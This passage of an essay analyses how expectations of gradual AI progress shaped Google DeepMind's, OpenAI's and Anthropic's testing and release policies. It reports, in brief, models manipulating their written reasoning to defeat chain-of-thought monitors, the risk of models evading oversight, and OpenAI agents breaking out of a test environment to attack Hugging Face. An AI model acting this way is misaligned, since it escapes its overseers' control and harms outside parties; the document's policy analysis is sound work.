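Google DeepMind also claims, citing figures from 2024, that general ability, measured by averaging over many tasks, tends not to jump. Owen found that forecasts of scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU, two broad collections of tests, were off by up to 20 percentage points when the model being forecast used ten times as much computation as those the forecast was based on. Gadre and others predicted a model's average error rate across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computation that went into that model.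 In the work on observational scaling laws described earlier, three underlying factors explained most of the variation in eight benchmarks, and the main one rose smoothly across a 100,000-fold range of computation.

An error of one point would be excellent for planning, but an error of 20 points could be the difference between a model that is mostly useless at something and one that is often useful. Later evidence also favours continuity. In December 2025 Shah told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, about work with the research group Epoch AI that combined benchmark scores since 2020 into one measure of capability. Progress on that measure still looked steady.

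A bigger difficulty is that safety policies mostly concern particular abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Owen found that scores on individual tasks were often unpredictable even when the average was predictable. The best evidence for continuity is therefore about general competence, while a company's capability thresholds depend on narrower skills. Shah and colleagues can reply that a sudden jump in one ability is tolerable while other weaknesses hold the model back, but the plan then relies on those weaknesses lasting.

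### Leaps on single tasks

The paper makes a more modest claim about individual tasks. On most tasks where researchers have reported sudden, or "emergent", abilities, performance jumped by no more than 50 percentage points. Its literature search found only a few leaps from chance to above 90%.

Shah and colleagues describe two such leaps in performance. One was GPT-3's on MAWPS, a set of mathematical word problems. The other was GPT-4's on Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Hindsight Neglect came from a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse, so it was an unusually hard case. Both leaps came with about a tenfold or greater increase in training computation. They point out that new models rarely use that much more computation than existing ones, though it has happened.

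The DeepMind paper also cites the work of Schaeffer and colleagues on partial-credit scoring, described earlier, but raises an objection to its own use of that work. People usually care about the all-or-nothing result, and researchers may think of a smooth measure only after they have seen that result change suddenly, which is too late for a warning. Some tasks, such as writing a program that runs correctly, have no straightforward smooth measure.

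Testers can partly reduce this problem by sampling many more answers from each model, so that an ability too rare to show up in ten attempts appears in a thousand. They can also limit their forecasts to problems that every model under study has solved at least once, but this excludes problems that no current model can solve, which may include the most dangerous ones.

Another weakness is in elicitation, because academic studies of emergence often hold the surrounding software and prompting fixed while varying the size of the model. Shah and colleagues suspect that the jumps might look larger if researchers also included improvements made after initial training, which can raise ability with little extra computation. Inside a company, staff decide when to introduce such an improvement. But if outsiders find one that works on a model already in public use, many people could suddenly gain abilities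 that nobody has tested for safety, even though the model's training computation has not changed.

### Why future AI might be different

Past evidence would be a poor guide if something about future AI made a jump more likely. Shah and colleagues consider several reasons this might be so and find threshold effects the most convincing. For example, many new abilities might appear together once a model can reason coherently enough. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model reason step by step before it answers, already works somewhat like this, since it improves on direct answers only in sufficiently large models.

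The paper replies that the threshold is only the point at which one method overtakes another. Average performance with chain of thought rises smoothly as models grow. The paper adds that other technologies also have thresholds, yet rarely improve in sudden jumps. This second reply depends on the historical evidence, so it adds little for anyone who doubts that history is a good guide to AI.

In 1959 the British mathematician I. J. Good described a more general threshold, in a passage that Google DeepMind's paper quotes in its discussion of acceleration. He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a critical size, and that, if so, the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. Language models are useful well short of AGI, which counts against the first half of his prediction. Some later threshold, such as the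 ability to do research unaided, could still matter as much.

Shah and colleagues judge the evidence for continuity "relatively robust" but caution that no theory rules out jumps. That summary is fair for broad ability and modest increases in scale, but the evidence is weaker for individual dangerous skills and weaker still for gains from new ways of using an existing model.

### The assumption inside the Frontier Safety Framework

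Eleven months before this paper appeared, Google had adopted testing rules that depend on gradual progress. Version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, defined capability thresholds called "critical capability levels". Google aimed to test its models for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). It roughly estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

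Google called the tests "early warning evaluations". It planned to design them so that it could be confident a model would trigger them at least one testing interval before reaching a critical level. The safety buffer was therefore about the same size as the gap between tests, and a company that expected sudden jumps in capability would have little reason to think that was enough.

The 2024 framework does not give continuity as a reason for leaving a gap between tests. However, five of the eight people whom Google credits with developing it, including Shah, later co-wrote the paper that does. The same belief therefore probably shaped both documents, but the cost of testing would also explain the gap.

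Google dropped the fixed figures in version 2.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). Versions 3.0 (2025) and 3.1 (2026) instead tie full testing to releases and to changes in the models. Version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September 2026, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability* (Rijo, 2026).

| Version | When Google plans to run full tests | When the alarm should go off |
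|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | At least one interval before a critical level |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | "Regularly", and on any model that might show an exceptional increase in ability | When a model may reach a critical level before the next tests |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | At a new model's first external release, then after meaningful new abilities or a material gain in performance | When a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment |
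| 3.1 (April 2026) | Before the first external release, then after gains that could undermine the case for accepting the risk | "Marginally earlier" than a critical level |

The newer rules handle some jumps better than a fixed interval would. Under version 3.1, Google typically compares an updated model with the last fully tested one after each round of further training, using general benchmarks and sometimes light versions of the early warning tests. A sudden rise in general ability would show up in this comparison and could trigger a full assessment, even if the training used little computation, but a sudden rise in one dangerous skill might be missed if the benchmarks didn't measure it. Google therefore now relies less on steady growth between tests and more on dangerous skills not improving much faster than general ones.

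Since version 2.0, Google has said it may test more often or move the alarm if the rate of progress suggests that its buffer is no longer adequate. A rule based on gradual progress should be adjusted in this way, but "may" does not commit Google to doing so. Version 3.1 also allows Google to reset an alarm that has gone off if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable.

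Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked capability levels", which mark abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another a model's ability to understand its situation and evade basic oversight. These levels give early warning only if the milder abilities appear before the more dangerous ones. The outside review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes them as an improvement but notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

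ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* records that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, according to Google's documentation for the model. In September 2026, Google gave only a restricted group access to a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Shah and colleagues had listed this kind of restriction among their protections against misuse.

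The assumption of continuous progress explains less about Google's promises to pause. Google said in 2024 that if a model reached the alarm level before protections were ready, it would put deployment or development on hold, or add further measures such as more precise tests. In February 2025 it said that its response "may involve" a hold, and that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar rules. Continuous progress does not require either change, and competition is a more likely reason, since Google argued that some protections are worth much less to society if other developers do not adopt them.

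### When AI does the research

Shah and colleagues see a significant chance that automating AI research would cause a large jump in capabilities over a short calendar time. They still expect continuity to hold, because the speed-up would come from a huge increase in one input, the research effort supplied by AI systems.

Their growth model shows how this could happen. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *I* the research effort. Then

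(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *θA*<sup>−*β*</sup>*I*<sup>*λ*</sup>

where *θ* is a constant, *λ* measures how much extra effort helps and *β* measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers *c*, then research effort is itself *cA*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*<sup>*λ*−*β*</sup>. When *λ* is greater than *β*, each improvement speeds up the next. The earlier example in which every doubling took 80% as long as the one before corresponds to a difference between them of about 0.32.

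Explosive growth requires the ratio *λ*/*β* to be above 1, and it is uncertain whether it is. The paper cites estimates by Erdil and others. For computer chess, which has the best data, the estimate was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The median estimates for several other kinds of software were above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model also ignores the computing power that experiments need, which leads it to overestimate growth, and assumes that the stock of computers stays fixed, which leads it to underestimate growth.

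Counting AI labour as an input keeps the assumption consistent, but it also means that progress could count as continuous even if a company's models changed drastically in a few weeks. Shah and colleagues answer that AI systems will have to do much of the safety work too. An advance that was sudden in calendar time would then look closer to the trend when measured against the amount of thinking done to prepare for it.

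This works only if the company assigns enough of its AI labour to safety. Shah told Wiblin that AI should be able to speed up safety research about as much as capabilities research, if companies are willing to commit the computing power. He was less hopeful about governance, which requires different skills and which people may not want to hand over to AI. He also expects an intelligence explosion to take years, partly because the first automated researchers are likely to be expensive and inefficient.

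Google therefore needs to know whether its own research is speeding up, but its threshold for this has become less precise. In 2024, the lower critical level for AI research included the example of a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress. The example in version 2.0 was double the rate of AI progress seen between 2020 and 2024. Version 3.1 gives no figure and requires progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Under version 3.1, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but did find that AI was taking over some parts of the work while humans remained involved.

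### Objections and replies

Mowshowitz called the continuity assumption "scary as all hell". He gave some weight to the arguments from other technologies, but thought GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had already been relatively discontinuous advances, at least as seen from outside. He expected more such jumps, especially once AI speeds up its own development, and thought they would affect society far more. Shah told Wiblin that an unexpectedly capable model was "pretty unlikely", because enough examples of AI development now show fairly smooth progress. Both could be right about what they observed, since the public sees only finished releases, while company researchers can also test the versions in between.

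One AI safety researcher who expects a fairly slow takeoff still put the chance of a very large jump at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% at any point before extreme superintelligence. The researcher meant a sudden advance worth at least two years of overall AI progress, or perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute. That would span more than three of Google's original sixfold intervals at once. These are one person's rough estimates, but a 10% chance is high for an event that could leave a company's protections several steps behind.

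Mowshowitz also doubted that smooth growth in ability would produce smooth changes in behaviour. A model may behave well until it becomes able to carry out some new strategy, and then change abruptly. Shah largely agrees that behaviour can shift, but for a different reason. He told Wiblin that a model's tendency to do bad things could change considerably from one version to the next, because small changes in later training can have large effects. He therefore wants this tendency tested before every launch where the case for safety depends on it.

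By contrast, Shah thinks the AI safety community puts too much emphasis on testing before release in general, and that the burdens of such tests are out of proportion to their benefits. If a company can roughly predict a model's abilities from computing power and labour, it learns less from testing before each release. His expectation of gradual progress seems to lead directly to his preference for less testing, although he stressed to 80,000 Hours that the opinions were his alone.

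AI capabilities can also outgrow a company's protections when progress is smooth. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control, but whether control has failed depends on how large the gap becomes.

Mowshowitz thought it reasonable to plan mostly for continuous progress, but his main practical request was for an emergency plan setting out what Google would do if one of its own experiments produced a huge jump. He thought someone would need the authority to raise the alarm despite heavy pressure not to, and staff would need to know what happened next. Shah and colleagues allow for emergency efforts after some surprises, but warn that these take too many resources to be a general strategy. Version 3.1 of the framework has a single paragraph on governance, which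 mentions escalation procedures without specifying who could halt a project or how quickly.

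## OpenAI's case for learning from each release

Google DeepMind relies on the expectation of gradual progress to decide which safety problems can wait, and OpenAI has used it to argue that releasing models makes later ones safer. Under its policy of iterative deployment, OpenAI releases increasingly capable systems, watches how people use and misuse them, and applies what it learns to the next. It published its fullest defence of the policy, *How we think about safety and alignment*, in March 2025.

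OpenAI wrote that it used to think of AGI as a discontinuous moment, when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

### From continuity to release

If progress is continuous, the next system will be only somewhat more capable than the current one and will probably go wrong in similar ways, so experience with the current system is the best guide to making the next one safe. Some of that experience comes only from real use, so OpenAI concludes that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". If progress is discontinuous, OpenAI says, a company can only practise for the decisive moment, which means treating today's systems more cautiously than their abilities seem to require.

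Gradual progress matters most to the claim that lessons carry over from one system to the next. A company would learn little from studying a chatbot if its successor differed from it in every important way.

The case for real-world use depends on a different premise, that laboratory tests miss things. They can do so whether the next model is a small step or a large one. OpenAI had some evidence that tests miss things by March 2022, when it reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* that deployment had taught it far more than research alone could have, and that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most.

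OpenAI also argues that society needs time to adapt to AI, and that people adapt by using it. This argument doesn't depend on gradual progress in the laboratory either. If a company's new model were much more capable than its last one, the company could still release weaker versions first so that the public experienced the change gradually, and doing so would be more valuable than it would be for a small improvement.

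The argument also assumes that releasing the current system does little harm, which does not follow from progress being gradual. Even if each model closely resembles the one before, progress eventually produces one that is too dangerous to release.

A simple inequality, which is not OpenAI's own, separates these premises. A release makes the future safer if

*t* × *L* > *H*

where *L* is the harm that its lessons would prevent if the next system were just like this one, *t* is the share of that value that carries over to the real next system, and *H* is the harm the release does, including any harm from speeding up competitors. Continuity is a reason to expect a high *t*, but it says nothing about *H*. If *L* is 10 and *H* is 3, the release is worthwhile as long as more than 30% of the value carries over. If more capable models push *H* up to 8, the share has to exceed 80%.

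### Wanting a gradual transition and predicting one

OpenAI had defended the same policy two years earlier, relying less on a forecast. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it wrote that a gradual transition to a world with AGI was better than a sudden one because people and institutions would have time to understand what was happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. Deploying weaker systems first would also mean fewer situations in which humanity had only one chance to get something right.

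These are reasons to want a gradual transition, and someone who feared a sudden jump could accept all of them. In its 2023 statement, OpenAI was much less sure that the transition would be gradual. It thought that an AGI able to speed up its own development might cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and it expected the final stages to go "pretty quickly" even if the transition started slowly.

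In 2023, OpenAI already described the first AGI as a point along a continuum of intelligence. But a continuum of ability doesn't determine how fast developers will move along it, or whether one of them might skip part of it.

The statement also treated gradual progress as something developers could help bring about. Many people at OpenAI thought the safest future was one in which AGI arrived soon and then improved slowly, partly because of the risk of a "compute overhang". If researchers worked out how to build AGI only after many more years of chip production, a huge stock of computing power would already be available to run it, and its abilities could increase suddenly. Building AGI early would leave less spare computing power for such a jump. This gives a company that wants gradual progress a safety reason to hurry, and hurrying also serves its commercial interest.

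OpenAI promised to change its plans significantly if the harms of deployment, such as an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits. It did not specify a level of harm that would trigger the change. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared the statement to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change starts to be a real threat. The comparison is harsh, since OpenAI also said it was already becoming more cautious. But the promise commits OpenAI to little, because OpenAI also decides when the harms outweigh the benefits.

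### GPT-2 and the dispute over caution

OpenAI's 2025 post used its 2019 language model GPT-2 as an example of how a company behaves when it expects a sudden jump in AI capabilities. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, and could write several coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full model because people might use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released a much smaller version instead, calling the decision an experiment and acknowledging that it might be wrong.

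Three larger versions followed over the next nine months. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different sizes of the model.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The largest GPT-2 model was only a small improvement on the second largest, which made OpenAI more willing to release it. But a team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda, and OpenAI's detector caught only about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company thought was too low to rely on the detector alone. Still, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of real misuse.

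In 2025 OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as the outsized caution suited to a world where AI progress is discontinuous. Miles Brundage, who had been closely involved in the release and later headed the company's policy research, publicly accused it of rewriting history. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that Brundage called the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. Brundage said that no part of the decision had assumed AGI would be discontinuous.

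OpenAI's publications from 2019 mostly support Brundage. The reasons they give for the staged release concern misuse of GPT-2 itself. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI used findings from the smaller models to decide how to handle the larger ones, and hoped to give other people time to adapt. In 2025, OpenAI gave the same two reasons for iterative deployment. Brundage helped write the 2019 report, so it is not independent evidence for his view, but it was published six years before the dispute.

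His account fits the later months better than the first announcement. In February, OpenAI said only that it would discuss its strategy again in six months, and it didn't describe a staged release until May, when it put out the second model. Its 2025 account suggests that OpenAI was also partly preparing for the future. It completed the stages even after others had released larger models, because it wanted to give developers of future powerful systems a test case. But a company can prepare for more powerful systems without expecting them to arrive in a jump.

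OpenAI may have reconsidered its wording. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes the passage as describing a level of caution "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power. OpenAI's page now uses "outsized" instead. It also says that the company "initially" didn't release GPT-2, but the version Mowshowitz quoted doesn't include "initially".

In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), calls the concern over GPT-2 a "misplaced worry" in retrospect, but says it led the company to discover iterative deployment. He and Brundage now both trace the policy back to GPT-2.

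Brundage defends OpenAI by arguing that it should be judged on what it knew in 2019. If a new model has a one-in-ten chance of enabling serious misuse, a nine-month delay may have been sensible even if no misuse follows. He worried that the 2025 post set a standard under which a company keeps releasing models unless it has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Gradual progress does not justify such a rule, because danger can grow gradually and still reach a harmful level before the evidence is overwhelming.

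Outsiders were also divided over the staged release in 2019. In MIT Technology Review, Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society group that included OpenAI, called it a useful experiment. Vanya Cohen, who had helped recreate the model, argued that withholding it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. If Cohen was right, the delay gave society less time than OpenAI had hoped.

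GPT-2 also shows how a company can make progress look gradual from outside. OpenAI had finished the largest model before it released the smallest, and chose to release them in steps over nine months. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, recommended that outside auditors examine models during staged releases. It suggested that a neutral board choose who gets early access, because auditors picked by the developer might fear losing that access if they published unflattering results.

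### ChatGPT and two views of the same launch

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was a smaller technical step than its reception suggested. OpenAI had fine-tuned it for conversation from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training early that year. OpenAI (2022) called it the latest step in iterative deployment and said lessons from earlier models, including GPT-3 and the programming model Codex, had helped reduce harmful and untruthful answers. The company made ChatGPT free and asked the public to report problems.

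OpenAI did not foresee how many people would use ChatGPT. Willison (2023) reproduces reporting that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch. Some who did bet on how many users it would have in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million within five days. Staff knew roughly what the model could do, but this did not help them predict how the public would respond, so a belief in smooth technical progress was of little use in planning for the social effects of a release.

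OpenAI later called the launch a Rorschach test, since people interpret it differently depending on how they expect AI to progress. Someone who expects continuous progress can see a fairly weak system whose millions of users exposed faults while the stakes were low, giving the company years to apply the lessons to stronger models. Someone who expects a jump will think that few of those lessons will apply to the system that matters most, and that the launch mainly drew money and talent into building that system sooner.

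Mowshowitz thinks this explanation leaves out the most important effects. In his view, ChatGPT set off a surge of spending on AI, brought OpenAI a great deal of capital and attention, and helped turn it into a product company. These effects don't depend much on whether progress is continuous. Even a committed gradualist has reason to worry about them, because a launch that attracts far more computing power and research effort will make dangerous abilities arrive sooner, even if progress stays gradual.

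### Competition between developers

A release can therefore give society less time to adapt than it seems to. If a launch gives institutions six months of useful experience but brings the next generation of models forward by nine months, those institutions will be less prepared for that generation than if the company had waited. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that deployment could accelerate an unsafe race, but it did not discuss this risk in its 2025 argument for continuity.

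In a 2023 paper, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used language model releases as a case study of how companies signal their intentions by giving something up. It described Anthropic as sending such a signal when it held back Claude until another company had released something similar, and suggested that ChatGPT's launch had spurred other companies to cut corners.

OpenAI can reply that somebody else would soon have released a popular chatbot, since several companies had similar technology. Paul Christiano's argument that a slightly worse version usually comes first supports this. If so, any one launch deserves less blame, but also less credit for preparing society, because a competitor's chatbot would have taught the public many of the same things.

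### Changes in training method

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each one changes little. He doubted that OpenAI's releases would be similar enough. OpenAI wrote the post during a large change, the move to models trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI conceded that lessons from earlier models or different training methods were "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

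Lessons from earlier releases can lose value, as one of OpenAI's main safety methods shows. When OpenAI trains reasoning models, it tries to reward only the outcome, not the written chain of thought, so that a model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning. Monitors can then check that reasoning for signs of trouble. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the company can rely on this method less and less.

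Pachocki gives several causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise some of those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any of it down. He hopes researchers can restore some of the method's reliability, and expects general progress in AI to depend increasingly on how confident companies are in their monitoring.

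This example partly supports OpenAI's argument, because the method declined gradually and the company's evaluations revealed this while staff could still look for a replacement. But it also shows that a safety method can get worse with each generation of models even when ability rises smoothly. Rohin Shah's point that small changes in later training can greatly alter the behaviour of DeepMind's models is another reason to think that lessons about behaviour carry over less well than forecasts of ability.

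Mowshowitz expects some changes in models' behaviour to be abrupt. He thinks greater ability may let a model defeat the safety methods used on its predecessors at about the same time as it makes the model's failures much more dangerous. A company's experience with earlier models would then be least useful when the company most needed it. He supports iterative deployment for now, provided that companies also use it to work out when to stop.

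He also distinguishes between models that a company runs on its own computers and models whose weights, the numbers that make them work, anyone can download. A company can withdraw the first kind if something goes wrong but cannot recall the second. In 2019, OpenAI's critics wanted GPT-2's weights released immediately, and the company eventually published them. Learning from mistakes requires being able to correct them, which depends on how a model is released as well as on the pace of progress.

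Other critics object to using the public for these lessons at all. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Nolan that gradual rollouts might expose people to harmful abilities before the company had dealt with them. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor, called the post an excuse for releasing systems before testing them properly in isolation. Gradual progress only partly answers these objections. It makes serious surprises less likely, but the people who suffer from an early fault may not be the ones who benefit from the lesson.

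### Models at work inside the company

A company can also gain a great deal from a model without releasing it. OpenAI's research now relies heavily on AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that by mid-August 2026 the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The typical researcher spent more than $600 a day on computing for agents, and the heaviest users spent more than $7,000.

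The public cannot learn much from this use, because outsiders neither see the agents' mistakes nor get practice living with agents. Many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to keep their most capable research models to themselves, which would make the problem worse.

Internal use can also cause harm outside the company. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Kahn writes that OpenAI paused some training in response. The company learned from the incident, but a policy that covers only public releases could not have prevented it. OpenAI's 2025 post recommends testing riskier models in isolation, but if the isolation can fail, such testing is itself a form of deployment.

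### What OpenAI has said since

In its 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that the risks of some future models might be unacceptable even given their benefits. It said it might test such models in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release tools that the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. It also acknowledged that it might be wrong about how progress would unfold.

That November, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) said the whole field might need to slow down as it approached systems capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. It contrasted two schools of thought. In one, AI spreads like earlier technologies and society has a chance to adapt. In the other, superintelligence develops and spreads faster than anything humanity has seen, and ordinary regulation may not be able to do much. Iterative deployment suits the first scenario much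 better, because in the second there may be too little time between releases to learn from them.

A month later, in *Ten years* (2025), Altman still called iterative deployment one of OpenAI's best decisions ever and said it had become the industry standard. By April 2026 his reasoning had changed. In *Our principles* he wrote that AI's emergent behaviours would become harder to predict, and gave this as a reason to deploy systems iteratively. He added that iterative deployment was not the company's only safety strategy, and that there would be periods when developers had to solve serious problems before going further.

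In 2025 OpenAI defended the policy by arguing that each system resembles the next, but a year later Altman defended it by arguing that the next system is hard to predict. Both arguments can be sound, since real use may be informative in either case, but the change of reason makes it less likely that the belief in continuity produced the policy. OpenAI was also using the term by 2022, more than two years before it gave continuity as the reason.

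Commercial need also helps explain why OpenAI releases its systems in stages. Altman and Pachocki (2026) write in *Built for broad benefit* that OpenAI became a product company in the period when it began to deploy its systems and learn from their use. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's reasons for iterative deployment are mainly commercial, and that safety happens to favor the same approach at present. The 2025 post is direct evidence that the company connects gradualism with release, but a company that expected sudden jumps in capability and needed revenue might well have released the same products, perhaps with longer delays between stages.

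Altman and Pachocki also called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown at the frontier when necessary. They expected AI research done by AI to set the pace of progress within a few years. In September 2026 Pachocki went further and wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He expected the next few years to bring "further capability jumps" at least as large as those since 2023. Change over several years could still be continuous in inputs, but his language is much less calm than that of the 2025 post, which described a series of useful systems. He also offered a different safety argument for building stronger models quickly, that defenders will need them against other people's AI.

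Altman supported slowing the pace that month too. He accepted that doing so would have a downside, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He told Fortune that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves (*Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026).

Altman did not give up the older argument. At a conference in November 2026, he described the year's incidents as lessons and said that contact with reality was the only known way to make AI safe, 凤凰网 reported in *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026). Two days earlier, OpenAI had said it was bringing in independent researchers from organisations including METR and Apollo Research to assess its models. Such outside assessments can give a company some of that contact before it releases a model to the public.

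## How often Anthropic tests its models

Anthropic adopted a fourfold testing interval eight months before Google set its sixfold one. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, the company promised to test its models for dangerous abilities on a fixed schedule and to strengthen its protections before a model became too capable for them. Anthropic has since made two major changes to the schedule and explained much of what it changed. These explanations help show which decisions depended on an expectation of gradual progress.

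### The 2023 rule

In the policy, Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Anthropic (2023) put Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are not yet reliable enough to add much risk. A model would need ASL-3 protections if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded half the time at tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. A model would also count as ASL-3 if further training, at less than 1% of the original cost, could give it these abilities.

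Developers train models in discrete sizes and serious tests take time, so a company may find out that a model is dangerous only after building it. To avoid overshooting a level, Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It also aimed to design the tests to trigger early, with a safety buffer equal to a sixfold rise in effective compute.

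Suppose a model narrowly avoids setting off the alarm. By the next test its effective compute may have grown fourfold, and it would have to grow another 1.5-fold to reach the dangerous level, at six times its original compute. Anthropic wanted this margin so that training could continue while staff ran the tests. The margin also has to cover errors in the tests. On a logarithmic scale, the buffer formula given earlier becomes ln 6 ≥ ln 4 + *e*. The scheme can therefore fail if the tests underestimate a model by more than a factor of 1.5, even when growth is perfectly smooth.

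A sudden jump in ability could undermine this rule, but faster growth in computing power would not, because it would only bring the next test forward. The buffer fails if an ability can go from being too weak to trigger a warning to being fully dangerous within a sixfold rise in effective compute. GPT-3's leap in three-digit addition, described earlier, took a 13-fold increase in parameters, and a sixfold rise in effective compute could cover much of a similar leap.

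In 2023, Anthropic planned for a model passing the dangerous level during training. Staff would immediately lock down access to the model's weights, executives would consider deleting them, and the company would revise the policy, perhaps by testing more often. Anthropic also suggested that more dangerous models, at higher safety levels, might need more frequent tests, such as one at every doubling of effective compute, or a larger buffer.

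Anthropic also promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, as the research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in 2026.

### The October 2024 review

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to the policy. In an October 2024 entry, the company reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four ways it had fallen short of the letter of version 1.0.

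Anthropic's staff finished the most recent round of tests three days after the three-month interval ended. The company said the delay let its teams improve the tests by refining their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation, and clarified the ambiguous wording on how to count the interval.

Staff had also replaced the placeholder tasks that the 2023 policy listed for testing whether a model could work autonomously. Anthropic thought the new tasks were a stronger test of whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. On one reading of the policy, however, Anthropic should also have updated the policy document.

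Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting and "best-of-N", in which testers take several answers from a model and keep the best. Anthropic believed there was little risk that it had substantially underestimated its models, and said it was now tracking such gaps systematically.

In one domain, which Anthropic did not name, staff had not explicitly designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. The company had no technique for predicting a buffer with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal "at present, where capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

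Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. It concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed a better way to track compliance. But weak elicitation and an unproven buffer are worse together, because the buffer is partly meant to protect against tests that underestimate a model. If both problems affected the same domain, Anthropic would not have known how far the tests underestimated the model or how much room it had for error.

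### The missing buffer and the longer interval

Anthropic's policy called for it to measure the buffer, but the company accepted going without that measurement and gave its expectation of gradual progress as the reason. This is direct evidence that gradualism shaped its safety practice. Someone who expected jumps would see an unmeasured buffer as a serious gap, since a model that had passed its tests might be one small increase in scale away from danger.

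Anthropic gave this reason in a review after the tests were over, so it may have been justifying a gap that it would have tolerated anyway. The expectation of gradual progress best explains why Anthropic was willing to accept the gap. It did not cause the gap, which arose because nobody at the company knew how to predict a buffer with confidence.

The longer interval is much weaker evidence. In version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic explained that testing every three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over more comprehensive tests and better methods. Someone who expected sudden jumps in progress could accept that reason, because one thorough test may reveal more than two hurried ones. A company short of skilled testers might make the same change whatever it believed about the future. The effort of testing explains the longer interval at least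 as well as gradualism does.

Still, a three-day delay does not by itself justify a three-month extension. Anthropic could have assigned more people to testing or allowed a short grace period. Doubling the time between full tests is reasonable only if a model is unlikely to become dangerous within six months. The company was therefore probably relying on fairly steady progress, even though it gave a different reason. How much it relied on that assumption depends on how fast its models were improving.

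### How much can change in six months

Under version 2.0, Anthropic ran a full round of tests when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. A model qualified if its results on automated tests in risky domains had improved by as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would bring, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Anthropic tracked these improvements by calendar time because it had no good way to measure their effect.

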